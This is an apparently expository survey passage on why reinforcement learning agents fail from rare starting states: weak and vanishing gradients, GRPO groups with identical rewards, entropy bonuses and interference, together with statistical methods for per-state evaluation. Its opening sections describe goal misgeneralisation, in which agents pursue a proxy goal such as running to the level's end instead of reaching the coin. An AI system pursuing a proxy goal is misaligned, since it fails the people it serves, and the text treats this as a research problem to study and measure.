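Langosco and colleagues found a more specific failure in agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward came from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that it can happen even when the training feedback is correct.

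On the training levels, running right worked as well as seeking the coin, so the agent could be a full solution there while pursuing the wrong goal. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the coin is away from the right end of the level. If training never includes such levels, the failure lies outside the start distribution, like the collapse in Amidar, but if training includes them rarely, the agent can be a partial solution.

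Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this for agents that can observe the whole level. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong goal is optimal except in levels with total probability α. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest, so its mean return is at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best mean return can therefore produce such an agent whenever α ≤ ε.

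Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice, and that the share at which it happens depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, agents kept favouring the corner until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese placed at random. In another maze, where a dish usually marked the cheese's position, 1% was enough for the agents to learn to seek the cheese. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

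An agent may pursue the intended goal from some starting states and the wrong one from others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with 122 cheese positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed. The agents reached the cheese in more of these positions as the share of randomly placed cheese in training rose.

Shortfalls alone can't distinguish a mouse that runs straight to the wrong corner from one that walks into a wall, because both earn nothing. To tell them apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on the wrong goal, and the agents that missed the cheese did well on it. The distinction matters for the remedy because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, an agent that plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding may pursue the wrong goal more effectively as its predictions improve.

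### Does a small average loss matter?

Asking how the loss is distributed may seem pointless when an agent's mean shortfall is only 0.01. The designer chose mean return as the objective, the agent has almost maximised it, and time spent on rare starting states might produce larger gains elsewhere.

This objection assumes that users' episodes will begin in each starting state as often as the evaluator's did. If half of a user's episodes begin in the one starting state from which an agent always fails, the agent's success rate for that user is at most 50%, however rare that state was in the evaluation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy is within ε of the best mean return under every start distribution if and only if its regret from each starting state is at most ε. This holds because average regret cannot exceed the regret from the worst starting state, and equals it when every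 episode begins there. The proof assumes that the agent can observe which starting state it is in. If the agent cannot tell some of them apart, unavoidable regret weakens the guarantee.

If the start distribution changes so that no starting state becomes more than k times as frequent, and no shortfall is negative, the mean shortfall can grow at most k-fold. For example, if no starting state more than doubles in frequency, a mean shortfall of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.02. If a starting state was almost absent from the evaluation but becomes common in use, k is very large and the limit is too loose to be useful.

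A failure may also do more harm than the reward reflects. If the designer penalizes collisions heavily enough, the mean return already accounts for their harm. But many tasks give 1 for success and 0 for failure, however harmful the failure is. The mean also doesn't show how failures are distributed among users. If all users are equally active, an agent that fails in 1% of each user's episodes has the same success rate as one that always fails for 1% of users and never fails for the rest, but the second agent is useless to that 1%.

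This also matters to researchers, who often use a high score as evidence of an ability. A researcher who concluded from MemoryDT's near-optimal return that it had learned the XOR of cue and arrangement would search the network for a computation it only partly implements. If the failing starting state were rarer, the mean return would rise, but the conclusion would be no more accurate.

The objection does hold if the start distribution in use stays close to the one in the evaluation, the reward reflects how bad each failure is, and nobody draws conclusions about abilities from the score. Sometimes it holds even when the start distribution changes completely. MemoryDT's look back would still take up only a small share of the 245-step limit if every episode began in the one starting state where Bloom observed it. A user who only wants the agent to reach the right object has little reason to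 fix the detour, but a researcher who wants to know whether the network uses its memory cannot ignore it.

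## Why training stops before every starting state is solved

A partial solution already earns almost all of the attainable mean return, so further improvement can raise the mean only slightly. The speed of that improvement depends on how often the agent tries the right action in the unsolved starting state and on how the same update affects the other starting states. Some training setups also have a stable end point where part of the task remains unsolved.

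### A weak gradient

Suppose an agent faces one decision with two options in a starting state of probability μ. The right option earns Δ more than the wrong one, and the agent takes it with probability p. Most policy networks compute a score for each option and convert the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. With two options, only the difference z between the scores matters, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expected return from this starting state is a constant plus pΔ, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The starting state therefore contributes

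μ · p(1 − p) · Δ

to the gradient of the mean return with respect to z. With μ = 1/4, this is 0.0625Δ when p = 0.5 and 0.0049Δ when p = 0.02. The gradient is almost 13 times smaller for the agent that most needs to change.

The delay is longer than this ratio suggests, because the gradient stays small while p is small. If z belongs to this starting state alone and changes at a rate equal to its gradient, p takes about 57/(μΔ) units of time to rise from 0.02 to 0.5, but 6.5/(μΔ) to rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Both times are inversely proportional to Δ. In MiniGrid Memory with a limit of 245 steps, replacing the look back with the direct route gains 0.0073, while replacing a wrong turn with the correct one gains 0.978. Starting from the same p, the agent would need 133 times as long to drop the look back as to correct the wrong turn.

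These figures assume the algorithm knows the exact gradient. A real agent estimates the gradient from episodes. With μ = 1/4 and p = 0.02, it takes the right option from this starting state in only one episode out of 200 on average, so about 73% of batches of 64 episodes would contain no example of it.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version of the result. Each prompt is a starting state, and the model's whole response counts as one action. The size of the gradient for a prompt is at most Cσ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses and C depends on the network and the length of the response. The bound holds whether the expected reward is high or low, so a prompt that almost always earns the same poor reward gives almost no gradient. A similar bound holds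 for PPO. Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch and the prompt's share of it remains negligible.

In experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base, both small models by current standards, Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets. On one of the three, the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, the standard deviation before training had a correlation of 0.48 with how much PPO changed a prompt's mean reward. The correlation was 0.05 for supervised training on correct answers.

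Poor exploration could also explain that difference, since a model that never produces a good response can't learn from one. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the gradient exactly. They trained each network to spread its probability over several labels for every input, and then rewarded a single label. For some inputs, the rewarded label was not among those the network had learned to give. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly succeeded.

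For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², compared with at most ln(1/σ) for supervised training. The two-option example behaves similarly. The supervised gradient is μ(1 − p), which does not vanish when p is small. Supervised training raises p from 0.02 to 0.5 in about 4.9/μ units of time, while reinforcement learning with Δ = 1 takes 57/μ for the same increase.

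### Prompts that give no gradient at all

Many developers of language models now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model produces a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the prompt affects that update only through any penalty for drifting from the original model.

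If rewards are 0 or 1 and each response succeeds with probability p, all G responses in a group receive the same reward with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight responses, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 and 85% at p = 0.02. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) also derives the expected variance of the rewards within a group, p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, which shares the factor p(1 − p) with the two-option gradient. The paper puts the share of groups without a gradient at 85% at the worst point of training.

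Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes. In very large groups, it turns the factor p(1 − p) into its square root, so the gradient at p = 0.02 is 3.6 times smaller than at p = 0.5 instead of 13 times. The gain is modest in small groups, which often contain no successes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 prompts with groups of eight. Prompts with a success rate below 10% or above 90% contributed 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO, compared with 14.3% under a variant that skips the division.

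Groups with identical rewards are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports them in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, again with eight responses per prompt. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. This increase need not mean that more prompts were stuck, because a group also gives no gradient when every response is correct. In the simulation, the share rose towards 100% because the model mastered more prompts.

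*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) counts only the prompts for which every response fails. The share of these prompts had a correlation of −0.86 with relative performance across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. The correlation alone doesn't show that lost gradients caused the weaker model's lower performance, since a better model would fail on fewer prompts anyway.

In a safety-training experiment, GRPO made no progress on a set of 30 prompts, and the researchers had to enlarge the set to 1,000. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) suggests that training stalled because most groups had identical rewards. With eight prompts per step, each prompt came up about 80 times in 300 steps, so the few that still produced mixed rewards would have dominated the updates. The researchers did not report how many groups had identical rewards, so this explanation is untested.

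Chen and colleagues described a set of mathematics problems as "unlearnable" because a model occasionally solved them but hardly improved during training. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and five training seeds. The reward on these problems rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 for problems labelled learnable and 0.380 for easy ones. The model therefore did improve on the "unlearnable" problems, at a little over a third of the rate for learnable ones.

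Chakma and colleagues also examined 218 prompts that the original selection rule had excluded because at least one training run never earned a reward on them. In a later evaluation with 128 responses per prompt, the model solved 116 of these prompts at least once. A prompt that gives no reward during training may therefore still have a small chance of success, and prompts like this take the longest to produce a gradient.

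### When the entropy bonus outweighs the gain

Let αH be the entropy bonus, where H is the policy's entropy and α is a small coefficient such as 0.01. In the two-option example, the slope of H with respect to z is −z · p(1 − p), and the total gradient becomes

μ · p(1 − p) · (Δ − αz).

Training settles where the bracket is zero, at z = Δ/α. The agent then takes the better option with probability

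p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/α)).

μ multiplies both terms, so a rare starting state takes longer than a common one to reach this point but ends up at the same p. The size of the gain relative to α determines the limit on p.

A simplified illustration treats the direct route and the look back in MiniGrid Memory as a single choice between two options and ignores any other mistakes, whereas a real agent chooses again after every turn. With a limit of 245 steps, Δ is 0.00735, and if α = 0.01, the agent settles on taking the direct route only 68% of the time. A discount factor of 0.99 penalizes the two-step delay more, which raises the gap at the junction to 0.026 and the share of direct routes to 93%. Shortening the limit to 50 steps has a larger effect, raising Δ to 0.036 and the share to 97% even without discounting.

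The direct route is still more probable in each of these cases, so an agent that always takes its highest-rated action would use it. The bonus alone therefore can't explain a look back under greedy selection, such as MemoryDT's. But it can leave the preference for the direct route so weak that a small error reverses it. With the 245-step limit and no discounting, overestimating the value of the look back by 0.008 would be enough.

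The bonus can also help an agent correct a mistake. At p = 0.02, z is −3.9 and −αz is 0.039, which is about five times the 0.00735 gain from the direct route and pushes in the same direction. This helps because there are only two options, so lowering the probability of the wrong one raises the probability of the right one. But a language model chooses among a vast number of possible responses, so extra randomness mostly shifts probability to other bad responses.

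Razin and colleagues tested this on NarrativeQA. Without an entropy bonus, the mean training reward was 0.101. Entropy coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 lowered it to 0.080, 0.024 and 0.011. Supervised training before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.537, which supports the view that the model had lacked a usable gradient.

In MiniGrid Memory, Bloom attributed the PPO-trained agent's useless actions to the entropy bonus, which the agent could exploit by mixing in actions that barely reduce its future reward. MiniGrid has seven actions, and several of them, such as "drop" when the agent carries nothing, have no effect in an empty corridor. With a limit of 50 steps, one wasted step lowers the reward by 0.018. If α is 0.01 and the agent would otherwise walk straight on, each useless action ends up with e^(−1.8), or about 17%, of the probability of moving forward. This fits the behavior Bloom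 describes, but the explanation is an interpretation, and a comparison with an agent trained without the bonus would test it better. Lowering the bonus during training is an obvious remedy, though it also removes the help the bonus gives when p is small.

### Interference between starting states

So far, each starting state has had its own z. A neural network uses the same weights for every starting state, so an update that improves the policy in one can make it worse in another. In MiniGrid Memory, for example, an update that makes the agent turn left more often in all four starting states helps in the two where left is correct and hurts in the other two.

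Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a minimal version of this problem. The agent sees one of two contexts, which play the role of starting states, and chooses between two actions. Each context has a different correct action. The policy has one weight for each context and one shared weight that favours the same action in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of success in the two contexts, and let x₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and x₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). With exact gradients and very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

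2x₁² − x₁x₂.

The term 2x₁² comes from learning in context 1, and −x₁x₂ comes from interference by learning in context 2, so J₁ falls whenever x₂ is more than twice x₁. For example, if the agent succeeds half the time in context 2 and less than about 15% of the time in context 1, it gets worse in context 1 while improving in context 2. Schaul and colleagues call a region where this happens winner-take-all. When both success rates start near zero, the agent has more than a 50% chance of starting in such a region.

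Once the agent has mastered context 2, x₂ is almost zero and the interference stops, but by then J₁ may be so low that its own gradient is tiny. The total success rate grows most slowly near J₁ + J₂ = 1, where its growth rate is 2x₁². If J₁ is 0.02 there, growth is more than 160 times slower than when both probabilities are 0.5. The learning curve then looks flat, although the agent has learned only one context.

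The plateau requires both a shared weight and training data from the agent's own policy. When Schaul and colleagues removed the interference by giving each context separate parameters, the slow plateaus largely disappeared. The same happened when they kept the shared weight but collected data with random actions, or trained the policy on the correct answers. In the original setup, 20% of runs passed through a very flat plateau. Runs that began with unequal performance across contexts were more likely to do so, which is one way the training seed could determine where an agent has a gap.

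In a version with eight contexts, most runs learned several contexts early and then the rest one at a time, with a plateau before each. Each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. This pattern would be especially misleading with many starting states. If an agent had solved 63 of 64 equally likely starting states and was stuck on the last, its success rate would stay flat at 98.4%, and a researcher could easily conclude that learning had ended.

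It is much less clear how often this happens in large agents. Schaul and colleagues hypothesized that plateaus in Atari games might arise when an agent learns several conflicting skills, such as eating pellets and avoiding ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, but noted that some agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus. Shared weights can also speed up learning when an improvement in one starting state carries over to others.

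A later comparison of gradients in language models is indirectly relevant. Chen and colleagues had found that gradients were less similar among "unlearnable" prompts than among easy ones, and suggested that the model represents the hard prompts badly. Chakma and colleagues noticed that hard prompts have fewer correct responses from which to estimate a gradient, so noise alone makes their gradients look less alike. When they used the same number of correct responses for both groups, the ratio of gradient similarity among easy prompts to that among hard prompts fell from 2.33 to 1.54. The remaining difference is consistent with hard prompts benefiting less from progress on similar prompts. It isn't evidence that learning easy prompts makes the model worse on hard ones, and Chakma and colleagues regard the cause of the slow learning as unresolved.

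### Learning what to store and how to use it

A memory task adds a difficulty of its own, because storing a cue earns nothing until a later action depends on it, and an action can't usefully depend on a memory that holds no information. A T-maze with one bit of memory shows this. Suppose the agent stores the bit that matches the cue with probability (1 + w)/2, and at the junction makes the turn that corresponds to the stored bit with probability (1 + u)/2. It turns the right way if it does both or neither, so its success rate is

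½(1 + wu).

The gradient with respect to w is u/2, and the gradient with respect to u is w/2. Both are zero when w = u = 0, so an agent that stores random bits and ignores them gains nothing by changing only one of these behaviors. This is a saddle point, so a small chance correlation in both w and u would let training escape, but slowly at first. With w = u = 0.1, the success rate is still only 50.5%. If the agent must also look for the cue, a third factor enters the product and weakens the gradient further. This may partly explain why Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents stayed at chance in the narrow-view task until they received a novelty reward for looking.

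At a saddle point, a small change to both habits at once still improves the policy. In other tasks, training can settle on a poor combination that no small change improves. *The act of remembering* proves this for a game in which the agent takes two actions, each numbered from 0 to 3, and receives a reward at the end. The agent sees the same observation at both steps, so it must use its memory to tell the steps apart. The rewards are below, with the averages an agent would see if it chose at random.

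| First action | Second action 0 | Second action 1 | Second action 2 | Second action 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| Average | −1.25 | 0.50 | −2.38 | 0.56 | |

The best sequence is 0 and then 2, which earns 1. But action 1 looks like the best first action, and 3 the best second action, to an agent that still acts at random. Together they earn 0.75, and changing either one alone lowers the reward. The proof covers an idealized algorithm that has the exact value of every action under its current policy and repeatedly moves the policy a small step toward the actions with the highest values. Starting from random behavior, this algorithm converges to 1 and then 3 with a binary memory of any size (given a fixed rule for breaking ties), even though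 two bits are enough to represent the best policy.

A modified recall task in the same paper shows how exploration can make the right use of memory look bad. The agent takes three actions, each 0 or 1, again with a single observation. Its memory holds one past action, and it decides at each step whether to save the current one. The sequence 0, 1, 0 earns the maximum reward of 3. The agent can produce it by saving each action and playing 0 when the memory is empty, 1 when it contains a 0, and 0 when it contains a 1.

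While exploring, the agent sometimes plays 1 first and saves it. Its memory then contains a 1 at the second step, so under the rule it plays 0 and earns −100, when playing 1 would have earned −10. The agent can't distinguish this situation from the third step of the best sequence, where 0 earns 3 and 1 earns 1. In the estimated value of the rule, each such exploratory episode counts against it by 90 and each correct episode counts in its favour by only 2, so one bad episode for every 45 good ones is enough to cancel the rule's advantage.

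In *The act of remembering*, the idealised algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy in this task, although its memory was large enough for the best policy. A larger memory solved the problem here because it let the agent tell the two situations apart. The designers chose the rewards to produce the failure, so the task shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

The same paper also reports results for PPO agents on two MiniGrid memory tasks, with the field of view reduced to 3×3 squares. About half of the LSTM runs ended with poor policies. Agents that chose which observations to save in a small buffer found good policies in every run, so the tasks were solvable with PPO. An LSTM has to learn how to encode the cue as well as when to store it, while the buffer keeps an exact copy. The difference in results is consistent with the coordination problem, though the two kinds of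 agent also differed in other ways.

Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning in a Simple POMDP*, removed all sampling noise. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay out 55% and 45% of the time, without knowing which is which. In one design, the agent can move freely between a set of memory states. In the other, its memory always contains its last few actions and rewards, so the agent can influence what it stores only by choosing which machine to play.

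The freely writable memory can represent excellent policies, as well as every policy available with a fixed memory of the same size. But when training started from random policies, it performed very poorly, and the fixed memory did significantly better. Training with the free memory came close to the best known policy only when Geiger and colleagues started it near that policy. Since the gradients were exact and the memory was large enough, neither poor exploration nor a lack of capacity explains the result. Each run was limited to one hour, so some may have been improving very slowly rather than permanently stuck.

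*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares learned memories with memories calculated from the rules of the environment. The agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and sees only which of four beacons is strongest. It has to stay on goal squares and avoid traps. PPO earned the best returns when its memory gave it 12 numbers, the exact probability of being in each position, so that it only had to learn how to act. It did worse when it also had to learn what to remember, even though that memory held 256 numbers.

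The ready-made memory also provided knowledge of the environment that the other agents had to acquire, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difficulty of learning two things together. The format also mattered, because training was slow and varied widely between seeds when Zhao and colleagues supplied the same information as unnormalised logarithms.

### Whether longer training would help

In the two-context model of Schaul and colleagues, the only stable end point is for the agent to solve both contexts. Likewise, the weak gradient in the two-option example only delays learning, because p keeps rising as long as it is above zero. But when p is small, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/(μΔp). If a starting state has a probability of 0.001 instead of 1/4, the delay is 250 times as long, and few training budgets would cover that.

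More updates don't close a gap that remains where training converges. The entropy bonus keeps p below 1 as long as α is constant, and once an agent has settled on 1 and then 3 in the recall game, no small change to its policy will improve its reward. These are mathematical results, but they apply to tables of probabilities, exact values and very small tasks. The bound from Razin and colleagues covers large neural networks, but it limits only the gradient for each prompt, not how much performance on that prompt improves through updates on others.

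The loss of gradient from identical rewards is the cause measured most directly in large models. Conflicts between starting states, and between learning to store information and learning to use it, are well established in toy tasks. Both conflicts are plausible explanations for gaps in large agents, but the evidence for this is indirect.

Training an agent for longer is informative only if the evaluator tracks the unsolved starting state separately. A rising success rate from that state means that training was slow, but a flat rate could mean either that learning has stopped permanently or that the agent is on a plateau where progress is too slow to detect.

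## Measuring success separately for each starting state

An evaluator who can list the starting states can check directly for ones the agent hasn't learned to handle. The evaluator sets the environment to each state in turn, runs the trained agent from it a fixed number of times, and records the success rate, mean return and number of steps in a table with one row per starting state. Each row should then be compared with the best that any policy could do from that state. The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as a row looks good produces too many good rows.

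### Listing the starting states

MiniGrid Memory with a fixed starting square needs only four rows. In many other simulators, the user can't choose a starting state directly but supplies a number from which the environment generates one. Different numbers can produce the same state. In XLand-MiniGrid, Reveron-Fonseca computed a fingerprint of each map from the grid, the agent's position and direction, and anything it was carrying, then removed duplicates.

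Choosing starting states at random is much less efficient than working through a list of them. With 64 equally likely starting states, 100 random episodes miss a given state with probability (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or 0.21, so on average about 13 of the 64 never come up. Seeing every state at least once takes about 304 random episodes on average, compared with 64 from a list. Even if a failing state comes up, it will probably appear only once or twice, and one or two failures in 100 episodes look like accidents.

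If there are too many starting states to run each one many times, the evaluator can group them into conditions and run different states from each. Each condition should be a combination of features, such as a particular cue with a particular arrangement. Even then, a condition's average can be high when the agent always fails from one of its states.

A row meant for one starting state can easily cover several. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) benchmarked simulated four-legged robots on thousands of random terrains, with eight episodes per terrain and a randomly drawn command in each episode for how fast to walk and turn. Some robots keep one command for the whole episode, which makes the command part of the starting state. If such a robot succeeds in 85% of its episodes on one terrain, it may be falling at random or failing whenever the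 command includes a sharp turn.

The same benchmark shows why each row needs its own best value. An episode counts as a success if the robot never falls and ends far enough from where it began. Some commands make the robot walk in a curve, so even a Spot robot that followed its commands perfectly would get far enough in only about 62% of episodes, compared with 95% for a Barkour robot. The trained Spot agents succeeded in about 61% of episodes on flat ground, which is close to perfect for Spot but would be a poor result for Barkour.

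In a small gridworld, a shortest-path search gives the best possible value for each starting state. Where this can't be calculated, the results of other agents can provide a lower bound. Gilewicz and colleagues count a terrain as solvable if at least one of their trained policies succeeds on it at least once. This avoids counting impossible terrains as failures, but it also leaves out solvable terrains on which every policy fails.

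### Sampled and greedy actions

If the environment is deterministic and the agent acts greedily, every run from the same starting state has the same outcome, so one run per state is enough. For MiniGrid Memory, four episodes complete the table. If the agent samples its actions or the environment has random events, each state needs repeated runs.

Sampled and greedy runs can give very different results. Suppose an agent gives the correct turn a probability of 0.55 in one starting state and 0.45 in another. Its success rates under greedy evaluation are 100% and 0%, as if it had mastered one state and failed to learn the other. Sampled evaluation gives 55% and 45%, which shows that the agent has learned very little about either. Greedy agents can also get stuck in loops, such as turning left and then right until time runs out, when an occasional random action would have freed them.

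Reveron-Fonseca samples actions, while Gilewicz and colleagues evaluate their robots greedily. The table should use whichever method the agent will use in practice. If a row shows a low success rate, running the other method is a quick way to check whether the agent ranks the wrong action highest or only takes it occasionally.

### Why the table needs episode length

Return combines failures and delays into one number, so mean return alone can't show whether an agent is always slow or sometimes fails. With a 50-step limit in MiniGrid Memory, an agent that always succeeds but takes eight steps has a mean return of 0.856. So does an agent that takes the six-step route but fails in 4% of episodes by turning the wrong way.

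The success rate doesn't show the detour either, but episode length does, as it does for MemoryDT's look back. From the starting state where MemoryDT looks back, its episodes are a third longer than the shortest possible, compared with 8% longer on average across all four starting states.

Episode length can't replace the success rate, since an agent that walks straight to the wrong object also finishes in six steps. Length is best averaged over successful episodes only, with time-outs counted separately. The individual lengths are worth keeping too, because an agent that looks back in half of its episodes from one state has a mean length of seven steps, although none of those episodes takes seven. A workaround that adds no steps won't show up in the table.

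### How many runs each state needs

Suppose the agent succeeds in all n runs from a starting state. If its true failure rate were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent succeeds in all ten runs from a starting state, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls to 9.5% after 30 runs without a failure and to 1% after 300. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the tolerated shortfall in mean reward is 0.05, the evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure to conclude that the starting state is within the tolerance.

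When some runs fail, the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the success rate. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate. It works badly for the rows that matter most here. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that it shrinks to zero width when every run succeeds or every run fails, and recommends the Wilson interval instead:

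[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Two other common choices are the Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals. The Agresti–Coull interval adds about four imaginary runs, half of them successes, and then applies the Wald formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) explains that this guarantees the interval contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, but usually makes it wider than necessary. The table gives all four intervals for ten runs, with any upper limit above 1 cut off at 1.

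| 95% interval | 9 successes in 10 | 10 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.71 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.57 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.55 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 1.00 |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often each kind of 95% interval contains the true rate. The Wald interval always contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval usually came within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but dropped to 89% with 11 runs and a true success rate of 0.95, which is typical for a well-trained agent with few runs per starting state. Agresti–Coull never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper–Pearson was almost always above 95%, so either is safer for ruling out a gap. With ten runs, though, all three alternatives to the Wald interval are so wide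 that doing more runs matters more than choosing between them.

Robot experiments often have even fewer runs. *VoLo* (2026) tested each robot system in 42 trials, three for each of 14 tasks. One system succeeded in six of its 42 trials, which gives a Wilson interval from 7% to 28% for its average success rate over tasks. The results are much less informative about any single task. A robot that succeeds in all three trials of a task could still have a failure rate of up to 63%.

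### Testing many starting states at once

In a table with 64 rows, at least one row can easily look bad by chance. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time from every starting state, and the evaluator runs it 20 times from each. The chance of four or more failures in a given row is only 1.6%, but the chance that this happens in at least one row is 64%. That row would show a success rate of 80% or less, even though the agent is equally reliable from every state.

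A simple correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of rows. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each of the 64 rows gets a limit of 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. In the same example, a row then needs at least six failures in 20 runs to count as worse than the rest. This rule has a 98% chance of detecting a state where the agent guesses between two turns, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a state with a true failure rate of 20%, so detecting smaller gaps reliably takes more runs.

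The correction also applies to good results. With 59 clean runs in every row, we can be 95% confident that any one row's failure rate is below 5%, but not that all 64 are. That joint conclusion requires 140 clean runs per row, or 8,960 episodes in total. An agent that fails 1% of the time would almost never complete them all without a failure, so a realistic plan has to allow for a few failures and use more runs.

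There is a further problem with the worst row. The evaluator picks it because it looks bad, and it looks bad partly because the agent was unlucky there. In the example where every state has a true success rate of 95%, the lowest row will usually show 80% or 85%. Its own confidence interval doesn't account for this selection. The solution is to run new episodes from that state and to estimate its success rate from those alone. (A greedy agent in a deterministic environment is an exception, because its results involve no luck.)

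Gilewicz and colleagues show the size of the bias by simulating 2,000 terrains, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and four episodes. If an evaluator picks the worst quarter of the terrains and averages the same episodes used to pick them, the estimated success rate is 0.19. By chance, about a sixteenth of all the terrains have no successes, and these make up a quarter of the selected group. The rest of the group have one success in four, so the average is ¾ × 0.25, or about 0.19, even though all the terrains are equally hard.

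To avoid this, they run each terrain in two separate sets of episodes. They use one set to pick the worst terrains and the other to score them, then swap the sets and average the results. In the simulation this gives 0.49, very close to the true value. The method uses all the data, but with only four episodes to pick from, some of the chosen terrains will be unlucky ones rather than the truly worst. The estimate for the worst quarter therefore tends to be too optimistic when terrains do differ.

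### The mean over the worst fraction

What Gilewicz and colleagues estimate here is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. To calculate it, sort the starting states by the agent's success rate and average over the worst fraction α. (CVaR can also serve as a training objective, but here it only measures a finished agent.)

An agent that always succeeds from 63 of 64 equally likely starting states and always fails from the last has a mean success rate of 0.98. The worst tenth consists of 6.4 states. The agent fails from one of these and succeeds from the other 5.4, so the CVaR at 10% is 5.4/6.4, or 0.84. Averaging over the worst quarter gives 0.94.

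If one state with probability μ always fails and the rest always succeed, the CVaR is 1 − μ/α for any α of at least μ. One failing state among a thousand equally likely ones would give 0.99 at the 10% level, which is close to a perfect score. CVaR makes a gap more visible than the mean does, but it is still an average and doesn't identify the failing state. If every state has enough runs, the per-state table and its minimum are more informative. CVaR is more useful when there are so many states that each gets only a few runs and the minimum is mostly noise.

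The CVaR calculation should leave out impossible starting states or use the shortfall instead of the success rate. In the 60/40 T-maze without a cue, for example, even the best policy has a CVaR of zero at the 40% level.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, proposed CVaR as a standard test for agents that train on many randomly generated levels. They sample 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, pick the worst levels, and run it again on those. In JaxNav, a simulator for robot navigation, agents trained with different methods had similar mean success rates over all levels but differed clearly on their worst ones. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) later applied the same test to Minigrid.

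Measuring the worst levels does not always change the conclusion. On four of the five robots in the study by Gilewicz and colleagues, the methods that did best on the hardest quarter of the terrains were also among the best on average. The gap between the mean and the CVaR can still indicate whether failures are concentrated on particular terrains. For Barkour agents that trained on gradually harder terrain, the mean was 60.1% and the CVaR at 25% was 51.9%, so some terrains were harder for them than others. For one group of agents on another robot, W01-TEK, the figures were 84.5% and 84.6%. Those agents failed in about 15% of episodes, but apparently not on particular terrains. Since the policies were greedy and the physics fixed, the commands are a likely cause, and a table with one row per terrain would not show which commands led to failure.

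### Why summaries of runs and tasks miss the gap

Reinforcement learning researchers have adopted better statistics over the past few years, but mostly for purposes other than measuring success from each starting state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that many claimed improvements rested on too few training runs. It recommended two summaries in particular. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme runs can't dominate the result. A performance profile plots, for every threshold, the share of runs that score above it.

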